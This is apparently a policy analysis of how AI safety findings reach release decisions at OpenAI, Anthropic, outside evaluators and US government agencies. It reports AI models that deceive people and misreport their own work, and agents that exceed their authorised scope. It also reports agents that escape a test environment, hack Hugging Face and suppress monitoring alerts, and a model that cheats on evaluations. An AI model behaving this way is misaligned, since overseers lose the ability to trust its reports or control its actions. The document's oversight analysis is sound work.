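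Afterwards OpenAI changed its standard of evidence for launches, promising to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, including those of deception, reliability and personality, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B results were good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase with volunteers. The rule gives testers' impressions more weight, but testers do not vote on the release. In its account, OpenAI does not say who made the decision to launch or how many testers had doubts. The rest of the account is fairly credible because the company admits in it that it heard a warning and went ahead.

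### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

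On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company now believed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it with stronger safeguards and tighter limits on who could use its full cyber abilities.

The finding clearly had some effect, since OpenAI accepted an inconvenient label and added extra controls. OpenAI also handled the burden of proof well. Its policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, whereas the shuttle's managers had asked engineers to prove there was danger. In its public account, OpenAI does not say who approved the release or what the advisory group recommended. Government testers also examined Astra before its release.

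It is unclear whether a threshold restrains a company that can change the consequences of crossing it. OpenAI found that Astra was Critical, decided what safeguards a Critical model needed and judged that it had them. A defense secretary, by contrast, has to ask Congress to change the rules on operational tests. In OpenAI's defense, nobody could have written good detailed safeguards in 2025 for a model that did not exist, and the company had announced that it would revise its rules.

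Holding back such a model also disadvantages people defending their systems. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.

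### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model after internal tests, and OpenAI confirmed in its November account that it had held the model back.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, including on what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

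Most of the detail comes only from the press. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted that the Journal's report did not say which ones. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed standard or was so much worse that nobody could have defended releasing it.

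OpenAI has not said publicly who decided. Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated should have made the decision. Jain's role as the spokesperson suggests that the safety staff's view prevailed. It is also unclear whether the advisory group made a recommendation or the board committee took part.

The decision fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, since the company blocked a launch over behaviour problems (misreporting work and exceeding instructions) despite gains elsewhere. But this time the testers had measured results and had identified a specific fault, so the case does not show that OpenAI would now block a launch on testers' unease alone.

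The decision was also easier than it looks, because safety and commercial interest mostly favored the same choice. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database, so another incident would have been extremely damaging. Customers already had a strong model in the previous Astra, which was less than a month old. Businesses also do not want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. The timing was awkward, however, since the cancellation came the day before OpenAI's developer conference. A model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test of the chain.

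### Warnings that come before the release review

A review before launch comes too late for harm that happens during training or testing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. If staff missed the signs, no finding reached a decision-maker, but if someone ignored them, a finding did, and better monitoring alone would not have helped.

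No court has tested these allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attributes the attack to an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Unlike an armoured vehicle under test, an AI agent may be able to remove a warning about itself before any person reads it.

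OpenAI has proposed moving the check earlier, into training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day the Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an aspiration for now. The Ajax safety case stated its conditions, but the minister later heard that the vehicle was "demonstrably safe", so OpenAI will need rules on who reads the whole document as well as who writes it.

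### In-house testers and unseen decisions

The people who produce most of these findings are only partly independent. They work for the company, often own shares in it, and report to executives who want to launch. They usually cannot publish a result that the company prefers to keep private. But they see far more than anyone outside, because they can test early versions, read internal records and ask a colleague what went wrong. By contrast, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In-house testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release. Outsiders with less access might have produced a more independent but less informative report.

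Outsiders cannot calculate how often these chains work. Reporters and users find out when a launch goes badly, but a cancelled launch usually leaves no public trace. Neither does the more common case, in which engineers fix a fault and release the model a month later. Suppose one company receives ten serious findings in a year, quietly acts on eight, and launches two models that cause trouble. Another receives two serious findings, ignores both, and also launches two models that cause trouble. Outsiders would see two bad launches at each company, even though the first acted on 80 per cent of its findings and the second on none.

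The opposite error is also possible, because a company may overrule a warning and be lucky, and the public then never learns that there was a warning. To compare companies properly, outsiders would need a list of every serious finding that reached a decision-maker and what happened to each. None of the frameworks requires a company to publish such a list.

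## What outside evaluators of AI models can see, say and publish

Outside evaluators usually see less and have less time than a company's own testers, but they can tell the public some of what they find. Private agreements set the terms of each engagement, so the terms vary widely. Many of the best-documented engagements involve METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without help, or Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using them.

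### What the evaluator receives

A model keeps changing until its launch, so it matters which version the evaluator gets. METR's forerunner, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and warned that a reliable judgment would need experiments on the final one, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early versions and the final launch candidates. Evaluators need early versions so that there is time to fix any faults they find, and the final version to check whether the fixes worked.

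Some evaluators also get a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which shows what it could do for someone who got past them. They may also see its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which companies often hide from customers. Without it, an evaluator who sees a model behave well can't see whether it did so because it detected that it was being tested.

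Internal records are harder to get. Anthropic gave METR unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a 2025 review of one of its risk reports. Readers have to take such evidence on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

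METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though it accepts free access and computing credits. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With that funding, it could probably survive financially if it lost a developer's goodwill, but it would find the access much harder to replace.

### A report that is ready on day fifteen

Suppose a company gives an evaluator access to a model on day zero and plans to launch it on day fourteen. If testing takes ten days and writing the report takes another five, the report will be ready on day fifteen, too late to inform this release, though it can still inform the next one.

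The evaluator could phone the company on day ten with the main result. That would leave four days to act, but an unwritten warning is easy to treat as provisional, as Thiokol's engineers and the Ajax trial crews found. If the decision-maker needs three days to consider the written report and the engineers need a week to fix a fault and retest the model, the evaluator must have access 25 days before launch (10 + 5 + 3 + 7). Any time the company spends checking the report for confidential material delays publication further.

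Apollo did not have enough time to assess Claude Opus 4.6 fully before its release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received early versions of the model in late January 2026, and Anthropic launched it on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence. Better experiments would have taken much longer, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this openly but released the model without a finding from Apollo either way.

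Evaluators can avoid the race by separating the evaluation from the launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whole companies over a set period and sent each a private report before publishing a joint one. This gives evaluators time to be thorough, but no release has to wait for their findings. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

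### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version publicly or internally. Anthropic included the advice in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, published with the launch that May.

Anthropic did not launch the version that Apollo had tested. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, which were far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic traced part of the problem to training data it had accidentally left out, and trained the model further before releasing it.

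The finding therefore reached the company in time and in blunt language, unlike the Ajax crews' findings. Its effect is much harder to judge, because Anthropic's own testers had noticed much the same fault and might have fixed it anyway. The published evidence that the fix worked also came mainly from Anthropic. A second test by Apollo, on the version released to the public, would have been a better check.

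### The assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and written answers to questions about risk. METR (2026) published its assessment on 26 June.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden information about the answers. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

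| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its conclusion depended partly on the company's own evidence. A summary that gave only "11.3 hours" would have left out almost everything a decision-maker needed to know about the measurement.

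METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it, and METR thought a conventional test before release could not determine whether it had. This reasoning is sound, but it makes a release rule harder to write, because a fall in detected cheating could mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

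Under its confidentiality agreement, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

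METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 had no visible effect on the release. OpenAI began a limited preview for a small group of partners on the day METR published the assessment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company limited the preview at the US government's request. General release came later, so OpenAI had time to use METR's findings. But METR had found no reason to stop the model, so the case shows little about what OpenAI would have done with an unfavourable assessment.

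### Six days inside OpenAI

On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for investigating serious misbehaviour by AI agents. METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The next day METR agreed to a much narrower investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

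Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

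OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records and invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). To read them all, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, so they had to give most of the reading to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

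The private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. At the top of the public report, the investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The evaluators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. With unusual frankness, they also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. But an evaluator who has full control over the text can still soften a finding to protect access for the next investigation, and no contract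 term about redactions would prevent that.

The independent analysis ran to 91 pages and the one OpenAI published the same day ran to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see the report before publication. OpenAI added monitoring and began rewriting its safety framework that August. Those changes are hard to credit to METR, because OpenAI was already under intense pressure to make them and the agreement kept METR from assessing them.

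In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. Their findings are probably more useful to the staff who run the monitoring than another account of July's events, because the staff can fix a specific weakness and invite the testers to try again.

### The case for limits

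Developers have good reasons not to let outsiders see and publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. But the same information can matter to a risk assessment. For example, an evaluator may have to describe a training method to explain why it rewarded deception.

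Outside testing can also create risks. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. METR had two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and others probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

These incidents strongly support having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment, but offer much less support for letting the company approve the conclusions. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

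The companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion to prevent this would have barred people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An evaluation group would then have needed a separate team for each company, which would be hard to arrange in a field with so few qualified testers.

Speed is another reason to limit outside evaluation. A company that waits three weeks for an outside report may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and defenders may go without a better tool for finding security flaws in the meantime. But much of that delay comes from starting the evaluation late. If the evaluator begins during training, the company can get the same findings without moving its launch date.

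### Evaluators with desks at the company

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. The arrangements the two companies have since made differ considerably.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. METR publishes its own assessments. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

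Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture therefore has business to lose if its findings are harsh, even if nobody at Anthropic mentions it.

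OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this task is narrower than the one METR had proposed, in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

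| Evaluator and task | What it can see | The company's power over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions, raw reasoning, written answers | Could block conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Could redact anything non-public |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
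| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Must approve publication |
| Apollo, embedded at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

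Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company keep the content of an employee's warning from the public when Apollo has no other proof.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, the dismissals will probably make other employees more cautious about contacting evaluators.

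Transluce's terms are the clearest about who receives the findings, because OpenAI's board committee gets the unredacted report. METR's right to publish at Anthropic makes its main conclusions available to the chief executive and the trustees, along with everyone else. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator delay a release, and findings published after a launch come too late to do so.

### The White House accord

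On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI have presented their embedded evaluators as part of keeping to the accord.

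The auditor and the committee could make each other more effective if the auditor reported directly to the committee. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors, rather than management, to hire and oversee the auditor of a listed company's accounts. CNBC's October report described the funding, access and reporting structure of AI evaluators as unanswered questions. If an evaluator reports to executives who want to launch, and those executives brief the committee, the directors could receive a softened version of the findings even though the company had kept every part of its pledge.

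The accord also has no legal force, so nobody could take a company to court for replacing an evaluator it found too demanding.

### State audit laws

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned another model for October, so a yearly audit would have come too late for most of those decisions. Annual audits are better suited to finding recurring problems, such as a company repeatedly launching models before finishing its own tests, because those findings also apply to future launches.

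California's voluntary scheme for designated verifiers, SB 813, will mainly attract developers who expect a good result, unless a favourable verdict brings some benefit. An early version of the bill offered developers of certified models a defence against certain injury lawsuits. That would have encouraged companies to take part, but it would also have made lenient verification more harmful, because people harmed by a wrongly certified model would have found it harder to sue.

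AB 1405, another California bill, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to notice when a firm repeatedly gives clean reports to companies that later have accidents, but it would not give auditors better access to models.

### External assessment under the EU code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to making outside evaluation part of the release process. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to the companies' own tests.

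A company can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, though a company could more easily qualify for it by offering terms that a good evaluator would refuse.

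The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That is about four calendar weeks, twice the fourteen days in the earlier example, and a finding would probably arrive before the launch if the company started the evaluation early enough. The company sends its safety report, with any available reports from outside evaluators, to the EU's AI Office around the time it puts the model on the market. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch.

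### Standards for auditors

All these schemes depend on some agreement about what an adequate evaluation is. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels, from short audits of a single system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would stop a company from using the word "audited" for both a week with a model and a year inside the laboratory. Most of the engagements described here would rank near the bottom of the scale.

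OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons on designing valid tests. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The two sets of ideas are compatible, and a useful standard would need both sound tests and sound terms. It would also need a deadline for giving the evaluator the model, because even a well-designed test on excellent terms cannot affect a launch that happens before the test ends.

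A standard could also cover what the company does with a finding, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, and OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how evaluation results inform its release decisions.

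## Where the results of government AI testing go

Unlike nonprofits, government testers of AI models can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, but they don't always have more power over the developer. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI need the developer's consent to access a model, and neither can stop its release. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and have a model taken off the market, but a developer doesn't need its approval to launch.

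| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Models, often before release, under voluntary agreements | Models, often before release, by voluntary arrangement | Safety reports around launch, plus whatever information and access it demands by law |
| Whom it tells | Developers and other agencies; it stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 | Developers, ministers and, for some findings, the public | The European Commission, of which it is part |
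| What can follow | The developer decides, though another agency has used export controls | The developer decides | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and fine the developer |

### CAISI's agreements and its lost directors

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It mainly tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons.

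Under such an agreement, a finding can go straight to the developer's engineers. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The people who received this finding could fix the problem themselves and had a strong reason to. A finding that a launch should be delayed has to reach much more senior people in the company, and CAISI can only advise them.

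CAISI is also weak inside the government. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became its director in April 2026 but held the job for only four days. He had given up shares in Anthropic to take it, but White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

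CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so nobody has to explain to Congress why its director was removed. The President must give Congress such an explanation when removing the Pentagon's test director.

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, as one of them. The officials had earlier made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These details come from unnamed people, but the lack of new published assessments is easy to confirm, and members of Congress began asking about it in August.

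CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt did not stop developers from receiving its results. But people outside the government and the companies could no longer see whether a developer had ignored those results.

### The reporting line in the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on new models covers only their cyber abilities. Three departments had 60 days to develop a classified test and a voluntary framework: the Treasury, Defense through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). From the order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a result should travel like this:

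1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which means that its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
2. Government testers run the classified benchmark. The order leaves open which agency's staff do this.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered.
4. Officials share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate".
5. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The two sides choose these partners together.
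6. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else.

| Official | Part in deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Decides |
| National Cyber Director | Advises |
| The President's assistant for science and technology | Advises |
| Director of CISA | Advises |
| Other Defense Department representatives | Advise "as appropriate" |
| Treasury Secretary | None specified, though the Treasury helps to design the test and the framework |
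| Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST | None specified, though both advise on the design |
| Director of CAISI | None; the order does not mention CAISI |

The officials who advise the NSA's director presumably see results, since they need them to give advice, but the order does not guarantee them the full assessment. Commerce, which had been the main civilian tester, has a say in designing the test but is not guaranteed a say on any particular model. Officials added the Commerce Secretary to the order only after a draft in May, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The order also does not require anyone to report results to Congress.

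The NSA decides only whether a model is powerful enough to be "covered", which is a much narrower question than whether it is too dangerous to release. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100. A model that completes 61 and one that completes 95 are both covered, and a developer told only that its model is covered cannot tell how far it exceeded the threshold.

Classification makes this worse because company staff without a security clearance are not allowed to read a classified result. The chief executive deciding on the launch could learn that the model passed the threshold but not what it did to pass, and engineers cannot fix a weakness they are not allowed to know about. The government could clear a few people at each company or write an unclassified summary, though a summary gives officials another chance to soften the finding.

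In the order's text, the 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as press accounts often say. If those partners then used it for three weeks before the public launch, the government would have had it for 51 days. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the order. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry wanted 14. An evaluator who needs 25 days, as in the earlier example, could finish in 30 days but not in 14.

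### How Washington stopped a model in ninety minutes

The order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing, but the government has still had models withdrawn from customers without a licensing scheme. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes the directive's legal basis as an export-control power that officials had never before used on access to an AI model.

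Officials first restored Mythos 5 only for a limited set of trusted partners. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with Anthropic on the security of both models. The bureau lifted the controls on both on 30 June. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI had privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

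This makes "voluntary" a poor description of the developers' position. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and more scrutiny from security officials. After what happened in June, companies have good reason to take an unwelcome result from the NSA seriously.

But officials can apply this pressure without the safeguards of a gate. The order does not connect the NSA's benchmark to export controls or specify what result would justify using them. An official could therefore stop a model on weak evidence or ignore strong evidence, and the order would not require an explanation in either case.

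### Seven pages and 28 messages

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day, officials previewed it to companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that some attendees felt they had received little guidance on how it would work, while others thought this was because the framework will change with the technology. The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though officials said they might include them later.

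That exemption leaves a large gap. Governments have less control over open-weight models after release than over any other kind, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first release, from the White House science office, had 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it except that Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

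On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of the other records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The fullest account of the government's index of withheld records is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known news site. The index lists 60 pages:

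- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September and 46 pages long in all, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could use powerful models before they had finished the rules. The government also said that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to Cairncross's office. If those lists are the only route to early access, a hospital or volunteer software project that is not already a developer's customer has little chance of getting it, however many people depend on its systems.

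The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what an unnamed White House official said in August, when he or she defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, or the remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

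### Changes since October

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The announcement did not indicate what authority the force has, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the companies' September accord with the White House, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

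An order of 29 September directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change in its reporting line matters more than the new name. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The published account does not name the office.

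Reporting more directly to the White House could help. A centre with $10 million and no permanent head is easy to ignore inside the Commerce Department, and people close to the President might act on a warning that a department would hold back. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology companies. Informal reporting makes that harder to detect because it may leave no written finding to compare with the decision. The Pentagon's test director also reports directly to the department's leadership, but the law requires an identical report to go to Congress.

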